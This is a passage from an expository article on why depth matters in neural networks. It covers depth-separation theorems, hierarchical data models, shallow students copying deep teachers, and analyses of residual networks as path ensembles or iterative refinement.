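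The failure doesn't prove that KataGo only matches patterns. Passing liberties from stone to stone is a computation in steps, since later steps use the intermediate results, and this passing would itself cause errors on a ring. A single large template for "safe group" could also fail on these positions. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by changing one liberty on one side of a ring and tracking how the effect spreads through the network's blocks. If the network counts in steps, the effect should travel along the stones and come round again.

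## What depth makes possible in principle

In a network that applies each layer once, a chain of dependent steps can't have more steps than the network has layers. Theorists have studied what longer chains make possible, and their simplest example is a network that takes a single number between 0 and 1 as input.

### Folding an interval

A layer with two ReLUs can compute the tent map:

$$t(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$$

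For $x$ up to 1/2, the second ReLU is zero, so $t(x) = 2x$. Beyond 1/2, the formula becomes $2x - 4(x - \tfrac12) = 2 - 2x$. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The map stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it in half, so 0.25 and 0.75 both land on 0.5.

A second layer can apply the same map to the result. As *x* goes from 0 to 1/2, $t(x)$ rises from 0 to 1, so the final output rises and falls once. As *x* goes from 1/2 to 1, $t(x)$ falls back to 0, and the output rises and falls again, so the graph has two peaks and four straight pieces.

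The same argument works for any number of layers. If $t^k$ is the map applied *k* times, then $t^k(x) = t^{k-1}(t(x))$, so its graph is a squeezed copy of $t^{k-1}$ on the left half and the mirror image on the right. The two copies meet at height 0, where the left one stops falling and the right one starts rising, so no pieces merge. Each layer doubles the number of pieces, and *k* layers give $2^k$. For example, ten layers of two ReLUs each make a zigzag of 1,024 pieces.

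A network with one hidden layer adds up its ReLUs:

$$g(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\text{ReLU}(w_i x + b_i)$$

Each ReLU bends at only one point, so the sum of *n* ReLUs bends at no more than *n* points. A zigzag of 1,024 pieces has 1,023 bends, so the shallow network needs at least 1,023 ReLUs, compared with 20 in the deep one. A deep network with twenty layers uses 40 ReLUs, and a shallow network needs at least 1,048,575 to match it. The shallow network stores each bend separately, much as the lookup table for the matching puzzle stores each answer.

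Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, showed that a smaller shallow network cannot even come close to the zigzag, by counting how often each graph crosses the height 1/2. The zigzag crosses it 1,024 times, which cuts the interval into 1,025 stretches where the graph is alternately below and above 1/2. A shallow network with 100 ReLUs has at most 101 pieces and crosses at most 101 times, so it often stays on one side while the zigzag switches. Telgarsky's bound implies that this network is on the wrong side throughout at least 40% of the stretches. Random guessing would be wrong on 50%.

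Residual blocks can fold too. When *x* is not negative, $2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$, so

$$t(x) = x + \big(\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)\big)$$

The part in brackets is the block's correction. At *x* = 0.75 it is −0.25, so the block outputs 0.5. Ten such blocks produce the same 1,024 pieces, and the extra ReLU after each addition in the 2015 design makes no difference because the values never go below 0. But the corrections have to be large. At *x* = 1 the correction is −1, which cancels the input. Blocks that made much smaller corrections could not fold the interval, and *On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) shows that their effects would, to a first approximation, add up.

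### Telgarsky's theorem

Telgarsky's general theorem compares deep networks with shallower ones that still have several layers. For every whole number *k*, there is a ReLU network with about $2k^3$ layers and $3k^3$ units that no network with at most *k* layers and $2^k$ units can approximate. The outputs of the deep network and any such shallower network differ by at least 1/64 on average over inputs between 0 and 1. The theorem also holds when the shallower network uses convolution and max pooling.

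The deep network in the proof is again a repeated tent map. Adding a layer can multiply the number of pieces in the function's graph, while adding units to a layer only adds to that number. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the theorem with older results about circuits of logic gates, in which shallow circuits need exponentially many gates to compute the same functions as certain deep ones.

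The exponential advantage appears only when *k* is fairly large. For *k* = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network would need more than a million units to approximate it. For *k* = 4, the deep network has 136 layers, close to the depth of the largest ImageNet ResNets, but the theorem excludes only networks with up to four layers and 16 units, which would be too small to replace such a ResNet anyway. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a newer version in which the deep network needs only on the order of $k^2$ layers.

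The theorem also concerns an unusual function, since few image tasks require an answer that flips a thousand times as one pixel gets brighter. Depth helps with this zigzag because repeating one simple operation produces it. Depth does not help with arbitrary functions, as Telgarsky proved that deep networks of this kind can't fit most random labellings of a moderately large set of points.

### Data built in levels

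A second argument for depth starts from the data. Pictures contain objects, objects have parts, and parts consist of edges and textures. Deza and colleagues summarise theorems by Tomaso Poggio and others about functions with a similar structure, such as

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_4) = h\big(g_1(x_1, x_2),\, g_2(x_3, x_4)\big)$$

The matching puzzle has this form, with `same` as all three functions. If a deep network's layout matches the function's structure, the number of weights it needs grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Without that structure, the number of weights can grow exponentially. The large reduction comes from combining a few neighbouring values at each level. Using the same weights at every position, as convolution does, helps much less.

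These theorems concern what networks can represent. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) asked how many examples a network needs to learn such a structure. They created an artificial task, the random hierarchy model, which generates each example by starting from its class label and working down the hierarchy.

In a small version, a class might be written as *ab* or *cc*. In turn, *a* can become *xy* or *zx*, and *b* can become *yy* or *xz*. An example that starts as *ab* therefore ends up as *xyyy*, *xyxz*, *zxyy* or *zxxz*. The network receives only this last string and has to classify it. It could work backwards, replacing *xy* or *zx* with *a*, *yy* or *xz* with *b*, and then *ab* with the class. Cagnetta and colleagues call alternatives such as *xy* and *zx* synonyms. They choose the rules at random, except that no group of symbols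 can stand for two different features.

Suppose there are $n_c$ classes, *L* levels and *m* synonyms for each feature. Convolutional networks with *L* + 1 layers learned the task from about

$$P^* = n_c\, m^L$$

examples, where "learned" means that the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. With eight classes, eight synonyms, three levels and groups of two, there are 16.8 million possible inputs, and the formula gives 4,096 examples. Deep fully connected networks showed the same kind of advantage, so it does not depend on convolution.

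Networks with one hidden layer needed to train on a sizeable share of all possible inputs, and that total grows exponentially with the length of the string. Cagnetta and colleagues measured this only for two levels, although they set a much easier pass mark for the shallow networks.

Synonyms stand for the same feature, so they appear equally often in each class. Other groups usually have different class frequencies because the rules are random. A network can therefore identify synonyms from their frequencies once it has enough examples to distinguish real differences from chance. The real differences have relative size $(m^L/mv)^{-1/2}$, where *v* is the number of symbols at each level, and the chance variation in *P* examples is about $(P/n_c m v)^{-1/2}$. The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$, which explains the formula.

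The hidden layers came to treat synonyms alike. Cagnetta and colleagues replaced groups of symbols with synonyms and measured how much each layer's activations changed. After enough training, swaps at the lowest level hardly affected the second layer or any later one, and swaps one level up had little effect from the third layer on. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because in a network without shortcuts, a layer that no longer distinguishes *xy* from *zx* can't pass the difference on, so later layers have to work with something like *a*.

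Real images may not resemble this model. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that a task like CIFAR-10 should need roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to the number modern networks need. But they had to assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, and such a wide range makes agreement easy to get.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved part of the experimental result. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, they showed that a convolutional network with *L* layers can learn the task from about $m^L$ examples, ignoring smaller factors. Their method trains one layer at a time, starting with the one nearest the input, and each layer learns to predict the class from a single group of symbols. They compare this to acting as if a shortcut connected that layer directly to the output. Networks are not usually trained this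 way, and the claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples still rests on experiments and informal arguments.

### What training can find

A network that can represent a function may never learn it, as the small networks for the Game of Life showed. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) proved that this can happen with the kind of function for which depth seems most valuable.

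Their main example is the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. Points in the remaining pieces belong to one class and points in the gaps to the other. A deep network can separate the classes by folding the pieces on top of one another, much like the tent map, while a shallow network needs exponentially many units to separate them perfectly.

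The accuracy a shallow network can reach, short of perfect, depends on where the second class lies. If that class's points are spread over gaps of every size, the network can classify many of them correctly by learning the large gaps, but if they all lie in the smallest gaps, it can do little better than guess.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, also fails in this second case, even on a deep network. After many rounds of cutting, the pieces are so short that the output of a network with random weights is probably a straight line on every piece. The gap in the middle of each piece and the two parts beside it have the same average position, so the two classes' contributions to the gradient then cancel out. By the formulas of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, a network with 101 layers of ten units can exactly represent the set after 50 rounds, but its gradient at the start of training is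 zero with at least 99% probability.

That calculation averages over all possible examples. A real training set would give a small random push, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the push is very unlikely to lead to a solution because the error is so flat almost everywhere. In their experiments with a two-dimensional version, five-layer networks reached almost zero error when the second class was spread over all levels, but did much worse when it was concentrated in the finest details. With another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, concentrating the second class this way made no difference if the networks were wide enough.

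They conjectured that gradient descent fails in general on functions that shallow networks can't approximate. If so, training is unlikely to find the zigzag with 1,024 pieces.

A similar problem arises in the random hierarchy model. When Cagnetta and colleagues adjusted the rules so that every group of symbols was equally common in every class, deep networks with a suitable design stayed close to chance accuracy, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The hierarchy was still there, but its lower levels no longer gave any information about the class. The simplest example of such a task is deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The networks that computed prefix sums learned to do this, probably because their training supplied the right answer at every position, which gave them the intermediate results.

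*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proposes that depth helps when each intermediate step has a simple statistical relationship that the network can detect from the available examples. Without such relationships, learning can take an enormous amount of time or data. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies functions made by composing *k* operations and proves that a broad class of learning methods, used as a model of gradient descent, needs time or data that grows exponentially with *k*. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that when deep convolutional networks are used as "teachers" to generate tasks, even a matching student can't learn those tasks efficiently. Real image tasks must therefore be easier to learn than a typical function that a deep network can compute.

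Labels for the intermediate steps can also make deep functions learnable. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proved that residual networks trained layer by layer can learn certain functions that require very deep networks. In this setting, the examples have many labels, some for simple concepts and others for concepts built from them. An ImageNet photograph has only one label, so a network can learn about wheels and windows only from labels such as "sports car".

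### Shallow copies of deep networks

If a shallow network can copy a trained deep one, the function the deep network learned does not need depth. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, tested this on speech and images. They trained a group of deep networks, then trained a shallow "student" to reproduce the group's average scores for every class. These scores contain more information than the original labels. For example, a picture of a cat might score higher for "dog" than for "truck".

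On a speech task, the student, which had one hidden layer and no convolution, had an error of 23.1% when trained on the original labels. A network of about the same size with three hidden layers had an error of 21.9%. When trained to copy the deep group, the student had an error of 21.6%. A much larger student reached 20.0%, close to the 19.5% of a single deep convolutional network. Ba and Caruana concluded that depth may make learning easier but isn't always essential.

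Images were harder. On CIFAR-10, networks without convolution did poorly at any depth, so Ba and Caruana gave the student one convolutional layer. Copying reduced its error from 21.8% to 14.2%, but a deep network with three convolutional layers had 12.0%. The student was about 30 times the size of that network.

Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a better teacher. They combined 16 networks, each with eight convolutional layers, into a teacher with 93.8% accuracy. Then they trained students of many designs to copy it, with an automatic search choosing the training settings and each layer's width. The convolutional students also had one fully connected hidden layer.

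| Student | Accuracy with 1 million weights | Accuracy with 31.6 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| No convolution, 1 hidden layer | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| No convolution, 2 hidden layers | 66.2% | 74.3% |
| No convolution, 5 hidden layers | 66.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 90.7% | 92.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% |

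Convolution made the biggest difference. Among the larger students, one convolutional layer raised accuracy by 17.5 percentage points over the network with a single hidden layer, and three more convolutional layers added 4.9. Without convolution, extra depth helped only a little. Width could not replace convolutional depth, since a student with two convolutional layers and a million weights slightly outperformed one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million weights.

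These results are good evidence, but not proof, that classifying small photographs takes several layers of convolution. Urban and colleagues point out that a shallow student might fail only because they did not train it well enough.

The best student with four convolutional layers was almost as accurate as the best single network with eight, which reached 92.78%. Copying helped shallow networks most. Among students with 10 million weights, it added 2.7 points over training on the original labels for those with one convolutional layer and 0.8 points for those with four. On CIFAR-10, then, part of the benefit of a deep network seems to be that it learns a good function more easily from the original labels, even when a shallower network could compute one that is nearly as accurate. Urban and colleagues left open why training on the original labels needs the extra layers. They expected shallow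 students to have little chance on ImageNet, but reported no results for it.

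## Residual networks as collections of short paths

A deep residual network may already contain something like the shallow students in the copying experiments. A signal can bypass any block through its shortcut, so it can reach the last layer after passing through only a few blocks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie, in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), used this to question whether networks with a hundred layers are really deep.

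### Counting the paths

Written out in full, the output of two residual blocks is

$$h_2 = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2\big(h_0 + F_1(h_0)\big)$$

If $F_2$ were linear, the last term would split into $F_2(h_0) + F_2(F_1(h_0))$, and the output would be a sum of four terms. Each term corresponds to one path: around both blocks, through block 1 only, through block 2 only, or through both. A third block would double the number of paths, because every existing path could pass through it or skip it. In general, *n* blocks give $2^n$ paths, and $\binom{n}{k}$ of them pass through exactly *k* blocks. Veit and colleagues call this the unravelled view.

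Their main example was a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10. It has a first convolution, 54 blocks of two convolutions each, and a final scoring layer. The 54 blocks give about 18 quadrillion paths, whose lengths follow the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in 54 coin tosses. Only one path passes through all 54 blocks. The average path passes through 27 blocks, which contain 54 convolutional layers, and more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. A plain network has a single path, which passes through every layer.

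Veit and colleagues proposed that these paths behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. An ensemble usually loses little accuracy when one member is removed, and its accuracy declines gradually as more are removed.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

To test this, they trained the 110-layer network in the usual way and then deleted one block at a time, leaving its shortcut in place. The error hardly changed, except for a modest rise when they deleted a block that shrinks the grid. In a 15-layer VGG network, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet also tolerated single deletions, although deleting a block that shrinks the grid did more harm there.

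Deleting more blocks at random raised the error smoothly, from about 6% for the intact network to around 20% with 10 blocks gone. With 20 gone, performance dropped severely.

Veit and colleagues explained this pattern by path length. A path survives only if it avoids every deleted block, which is less likely for a long path. When *d* of the *n* blocks are deleted, the share of paths of length *x* that survive is $\binom{n-d}{x} / \binom{n}{x}$. For 54 blocks, the formula gives these shares:

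| Blocks in the path | 1 block deleted | 10 blocks deleted | 20 blocks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | 0.0000003% |

Short paths clearly survive deletions better than long ones. But deleting ten blocks still destroys about 90% of the paths through ten blocks, so if the network is a collection of short paths, it is surprising that it still classified about 80% of the pictures correctly.

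In another experiment, Veit and colleagues swapped random pairs of blocks within the trained network. Again the error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling, measured by the rank correlation between the old and new orders. The lowest correlation they reported was about 0.84, which means that about 92% of all pairs of blocks were still in their original order. The experiment therefore shows only that the network tolerates some reordering.

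### Why robustness does not show independence

The unravelled view has a mathematical weakness, since treating paths separately can miss a block's response to their sum. Let the input be 2, let block 1 always add 3, and let block 2 add $\text{ReLU}(h - 4)$, where $h$ is the running sum. Block 1 raises the sum to 5, block 2 adds 1, and the output is 6. In the unravelled sum, however, block 2 would process the input and block 1's correction separately, adding $\text{ReLU}(2 - 4) + \text{ReLU}(3 - 4) = 0$ instead of 1.

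Reviewers of *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) raised the same problem before publication, in comments available on NIPS's page for the paper. One points out that the split into $2^n$ paths is exact only if the blocks are linear. Another complains that the paper never defines "ensemble" and suggests weakening the claim to "behave like exponential ensembles". A third notes that the members of a normal ensemble are trained separately, whereas these paths share weights and are trained together.

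A simpler explanation for the deletion results is that each block's correction is small compared with the running sum, so removing one changes little, whether or not later blocks use it. One NIPS reviewer had found small corrections in their own experiments on deep residual networks, as He and colleagues also reported. The reviewer added that an ensemble could be an "echo chamber" in which every member votes the same way, and that the paper's experiments could not rule this out.

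The small size of residual corrections probably also explains much of the contrast with VGG. Skipping a plain layer *f* is the same as removing a correction of $f(h) - h$. That correction is usually large, because the layer replaces its input with new features and the next layer was trained on those features. VGG's collapse therefore shows that its layers can't replace one another, but it doesn't show that they compute in steps.

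A network can also depend on intermediate results and still work after losing any one block. Suppose blocks 3 and 5 both add a signal for a wheel to the residual stream, and block 12 depends on that signal to detect a car. Deleting either block leaves the signal in place, so each looks unnecessary, but deleting both disables the car detector. Average error can hide specialised steps as well. If a block matters for only one picture in 500, deleting it can raise the average error by at most 0.2 percentage points.

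These objections don't undermine the main observation that many of this network's blocks can be removed individually without changing how it classifies most CIFAR-10 pictures. That would be strange if every picture needed a strict chain of 54 steps. The experiments are evidence against such a chain, but not against one of five or ten steps with some redundancy.

### Where the gradient comes from

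Veit and colleagues made a separate argument from training. To reach the early layers, the gradient of the network's error passes back through the blocks, and each block multiplies it by one factor:

$$\frac{\partial h_n}{\partial h_0} = (1 + F_n')\cdots(1 + F_2')(1 + F_1')$$

Here $F_i'$ is the derivative of block *i*'s correction, which describes how the correction changes when its input changes slightly. Multiplying out the brackets gives $2^n$ terms, so the gradient, unlike the output, is a sum over paths.

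Veit and colleagues sent images forward through a whole trained network, then sent the gradient back along randomly chosen paths, taking 1,000 measurements for each path length. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. They multiplied the average gradient size at each length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

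A rough calculation gives nearly the same range. Suppose each block on a path cuts the gradient to a quarter. Paths of length *k* then contribute in proportion to $\binom{54}{k}(1/4)^k$. The average length, weighted by contribution, is 10.8 blocks, and about 98% of the total comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks. If each block cut the gradient only to half, the average would be 18 blocks, and with no cut it would be 27. The effective length therefore depends on how much each block cuts the gradient, which can change as the network learns. Etai Littwin and Lior Wolf found in 2016 that the virtual ensemble becomes deeper during training, so a measurement at one stage does not describe the whole process.

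Multiplying the number of paths by their average gradient also ignores direction. Gradients from different paths can cancel, so the calculation gives only a rough estimate of how much paths of each length contribute.

Veit and colleagues checked their conclusion by retraining the network with only 23 of its 54 blocks, chosen at random for each small batch of pictures. This made the average path 11.5 blocks long. The error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, which was not a statistically significant difference. Training evidently does not need all 54 blocks at once. But 23 blocks contain 46 convolutional layers, more than the entire 34-layer ResNet, and every block was still trained on some batches.

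Veit and colleagues concluded that residual networks avoid vanishing gradients by providing short routes, not by keeping the gradient strong through their entire depth. This is a plausible account of training, but it does not imply that the trained network computes a shallow function. In the two-block example, the running sum is 5 when block 1 is present. This is above block 2's threshold of 4, so block 2 has a derivative of 1, and the path that skips block 1 and passes through block 2 can carry a gradient. Without block 1, the sum is 2 and block 2's derivative is 0. A path that passes through only one block may therefore still depend on the outputs of other blocks, because they determine which ReLUs are active along it.

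Paths of 10 to 34 layers are also short only compared with 110 layers. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 and the ten-layer folding network would both fit within that depth.

### An exact expansion for small corrections

Dherin and Munn put the ensemble idea on firmer mathematical ground. They multiplied every block's correction by a number $\lambda$ and expanded the result in powers of $\lambda$. If $z$ is the activations entering the first block, the output after *n* blocks is

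$$z + \lambda \sum_{i} F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\,F_i(z) + \dots$$

The terms in $\lambda$ do resemble an ensemble. Each block processes the same original activations, and the network adds up the outputs. A network with 54 blocks has 54 such terms.

Each term in $\lambda^2$ involves two blocks, and 54 blocks give 1,431 such terms. Block *i* computes a correction, and the derivative of block *j* converts it into a change in block *j*'s own correction. Dherin and Munn point out that this is not the same as feeding one block's output into the other. For example, let $z = 2$, $F_1(z) = 3$, $F_2(z) = z^2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The derivative of $z^2$ at 2 is 4, so the second-order term is 0.01 × 4 × 3 = 0.12. The expansion to second order gives 2 + 0.7 + 0.12 = 2.82, and the exact output is 2.829. Feeding $F_1$'s output into $F_2$ would give $3^2 = 9$ instead of the product 4 × 3 =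 12.

The higher-order terms represent how one block changes what another does, so they cannot be the predictions of separate models. Dherin and Munn describe greater depth as mathematically equivalent to a larger ensemble, but their formula supports this only for the first-order part, if "ensemble" has its ordinary meaning. A computation in steps would appear in the higher-order terms.

The expansion also works best when corrections are small. In the example with a threshold of 4, block 2's derivative at the original input is 0, so the second-order term is 0. This is correct for $\lambda$ below 2/3, because block 1 does not raise the sum above 4. At $\lambda = 1$, block 2 switches on and adds 1, which cannot be predicted from its derivative at the original input.

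Dherin and Munn used the expansion to explain why very deep residual networks need batch normalisation or something similar. The number of terms doubles with each block, so the output can grow out of control. Setting $\lambda = 1/n$ prevents this, because it turns the sum over blocks into an average. It also makes the higher-order terms small, since those of order *k* add up to roughly $1/k!$ of the size of a typical term. With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the higher-order terms have more influence.

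They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with each setting. The table gives test accuracy, and a dash means that training failed.

| | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$, with batch normalisation | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| $\lambda = 1$, without it | 85.2% | – | – |
| $\lambda = 1/n$, without it | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$, without it | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

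With 1,000 blocks, accuracy was more than five percentage points higher with $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ than with $\lambda = 1/n$. Dherin and Munn suggest that $1/n$ may suppress the higher-order terms too much, which would mean the network benefits from interactions between blocks. But a smaller $\lambda$ also weakens each block's direct contribution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the interactions. The networks with batch normalisation became slightly less accurate as they got deeper. The 1,000-block networks had half as many channels because of memory limits, but even at full width, the larger "ensemble" in a 100-block network was no more accurate than the one in a ten-block network.

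### Paths of mixed and equal length

Having both short and long paths could help a network even if no path is a separate model. This is difficult to test because shortcuts also make training easier. In *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand avoided much of this problem by starting with an already trained network.

They first showed that shortcuts change what a block of a given size can compute. A residual block can return any input unchanged, but a plain layer of the same width can't, because ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A plain layer with twice the width can do it if the inputs stay within known bounds, by shifting the values above zero before ReLU and back afterwards. This is consistent with He and colleagues' point that extra plain layers could copy their input, because activations that have just passed through ReLU are never negative.

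The experiment used RepVGG-A2, a 23-layer convolutional network with 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet. It has shortcuts around linear operations but none around ReLUs, so every path passes through the same number of ReLUs. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand replaced each ReLU with a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by an adjustable slope $\alpha$. This function is an ordinary ReLU at $\alpha = 0$ and does nothing at $\alpha = 1$. They then trained the network for ten more passes through ImageNet, with a penalty that pushed the slopes towards 1.

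In one version, each channel had its own slope, so some channels in a layer could become linear while others stayed nonlinear. This produced a mixture of short and long paths, much like a ResNet's. In the other version, all the channels in a layer shared a slope, so the whole layer either stayed nonlinear or became linear, and all paths remained equally long. The researchers measured path length by counting only nonlinear operations, and compared networks with the same average path length.

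The two kinds of network were about equally accurate until the average path length fell below roughly 12. Below that, the mixed-length networks were more accurate, and their advantage grew as the paths became shorter. On CIFAR-10, the difference appeared only below an average length of about 4, which suggests that harder tasks need more nonlinear operations.

Besides unequal path lengths, this gap could come from differences in how precisely each method can choose what to keep. The mixed-length method had nearly 7,800 more slopes to adjust, so it could preserve the most useful nonlinear channels one by one, while the other method had to keep or discard whole layers. The extra slopes make up only 0.03% of the network's parameters, and giving the fixed-length networks additional parameters barely reduced the gap, but the difference in precision remains.

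In a further comparison, the researchers started from a 56-layer ResNet, and the gap mostly disappeared for average path lengths above 4. Discarding whole layers was just as crude in this case, but the shortcuts still provided paths of different lengths. This is good evidence that the mixture of path lengths itself helps, though some of the gap returned in the shortest networks.

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand acknowledge that networks trained from scratch might behave differently, and that their procedure might not find the best network of either kind. They present the result as adding to earlier indications that shortcuts do more than ease training. The result also complicates the short-path view, because the best-performing networks had both short and long paths.

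### What blocks compute only together

Deleting a block removes everything it contributes, including work that has nothing to do with other blocks. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, separate out the part that exists only when several layers act together. Let $H_S$ be the result of running only the blocks in a set *S*, in their normal order, with every other block skipped. For two blocks, the connected component is

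$$U = H_{\{1,2\}} - H_{\{1\}} - H_{\{2\}} + H_{\emptyset}$$

In the threshold example, with an input of 2, running both blocks gives 6, block 1 alone gives 5, block 2 alone gives 2, and running neither gives 2. So

$$U = 6 - 5 - 2 + 2 = 1$$

This is the part that the unravelled sum left out. If block 2 made the same correction with or without block 1, *U* would be 0.

For three blocks, the calculation takes the output of running all three, subtracts the output of each pair, adds back the output of each single block, and subtracts the original input. The remainder is the part of the output that no smaller group of the three produces. A set of *k* blocks needs $2^k$ runs, and Kim and Lim stopped at sets of six.

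If *U* is non-zero, one block's correction must depend on another's, but the dependence can be trivial. Suppose two linear blocks each double their input. For an input of 2, the output is 8 with both blocks, 4 with either one alone, and 2 with neither, so *U* is 8 − 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. Yet a single linear layer could replace both blocks by multiplying by 4. In general, if the corrections are $ah$ and $bh$, then $U = abh$.

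Dherin and Munn's second-order term, $F_2'(h)F_1(h)$, could help separate the two cases. It equals *U* exactly for linear blocks, but in the threshold example it is 0 while *U* is 1. The difference between *U* and this term therefore measures the part of the interaction that a linear response would not produce.

Kim and Lim measured *U* in seven language transformers from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, whose developers released copies from different stages of training. They divided the size of *U* by the size of the last layer's actual update. This ratio is 1 in the threshold example and 0.5 for the two doubling blocks. It can exceed 1, so it isn't the share of the update that comes from interaction.

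They also tested whether the connected component affects the model's predictions. After the last layer in a group, they subtracted *U* from the residual stream and ran the remaining layers as usual. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same size. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. The table gives the results for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers.

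| Adjacent layers | Relative size of *U* before training | Relative size after training | Perplexity after removing *U* | Perplexity after removing a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 6.6 times normal | 3.0 times |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 809 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 63 times | 5.4 times |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1,472 times | 162 times |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 1,253 times | 898 times |

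The relative size of *U* grew by a factor of 1.6 to 64 in all seven models and for every group size. In Pythia-1.4B, the growth became clear only after the model had trained on about 2.1 billion tokens. Removing *U* did more damage than removing a random vector in all 35 comparisons, although the difference was sometimes small. For groups of four layers in Amber-7B, removing *U* raised perplexity to 1.1 times normal, while removing a random vector raised it to 1.04 times.

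The growth in larger groups is the most informative result, because pairs of layers already had a relative *U* of 0.30 with random weights, which shows that two layers can interact without any learning. Groups of six layers had almost no interaction at first but a large amount after training. This is strong evidence that training makes the layers of these models depend on one another, and counts against describing them as collections of nearly independent corrections.

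The removal test is less conclusive than its largest results make it appear. Later layers probably respond to the directions that earlier layers write to but not to most random ones, so removing almost any part of a layer's real update might do more harm than removing random noise. A stricter control would remove an equally large part of the update that does not depend on the earlier layers. Kim and Lim also caution that skipping layers puts the model into states it would not normally reach, and that they measured only neighbouring layers.

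They also compared *U* with ordinary deletion. Removing the four neighbouring layers of Pythia-6.9B with the weakest interaction raised the perplexity from 19.3 to 39.7, while removing the four with the strongest raised it to 8,145.7. But the two measures can give different results, because a layer can do essential work that doesn't depend on its neighbours, and one that depends heavily on them can be easy to replace. In Pythia-1B, removing the pair of layers with the weakest interaction, which was an early pair, raised the perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1, while removing the pair with the strongest raised it only to 90.6.

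Results from language transformers do not carry over directly to image classifiers. But the formula for *U* requires only blocks that add to a shared stream, so researchers could apply it within a stage of the 54-block network that Veit and colleagues studied. Deleting a single block from that network does little harm. If *U* were still large, the blocks would depend on one another, and others would be able to compensate for a deleted block. If *U* were close to zero, the network would be much closer to a sum of separate corrections.

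## Residual blocks as repeated refinement

Blocks can depend heavily on one another without each computing new features, if every block corrects the output of the earlier ones. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that residual networks work this way. In their view, a group of successive layers keeps improving its estimates of the same features, rather than building increasingly abstract ones as the textbook account describes.

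In a ResNet, the natural group is a stage, whose blocks all write to the same channels. On this view, new representations arise mainly between stages. Suppose one channel represents "wheel here" and its correct value is 1. Successive blocks might move it from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Deleting one block leaves a slightly worse estimate of the same quantity, in the same channel that later blocks read. This explains the tolerance of residual networks to deleted blocks at least as well as the ensemble view does, and it doesn't require the blocks to be independent.

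### A step down the loss gradient

Why should training produce blocks like this? Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues gave a reason in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is, when the final classifier reads the activations $h$ directly. If a block's correction is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}\big(h_i + F_i(h_i)\big) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + F_i(h_i)\cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_i)}{\partial h_i}$$

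The last term multiplies the correction by the gradient, number by number, and adds up the products. With a gradient of (2, −1) and a correction of (−0.1, 0.1), it is −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3, so the block lowers the loss by about 0.3. Applying the same expansion to every block in turn gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_0) + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} F_i(h_i)\cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_i)}{\partial h_i}$$

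Training lowers the left-hand side, and it can do so by making the terms on the right negative. Each block then moves the activations in a direction that reduces the loss, much as gradient descent moves the weights.

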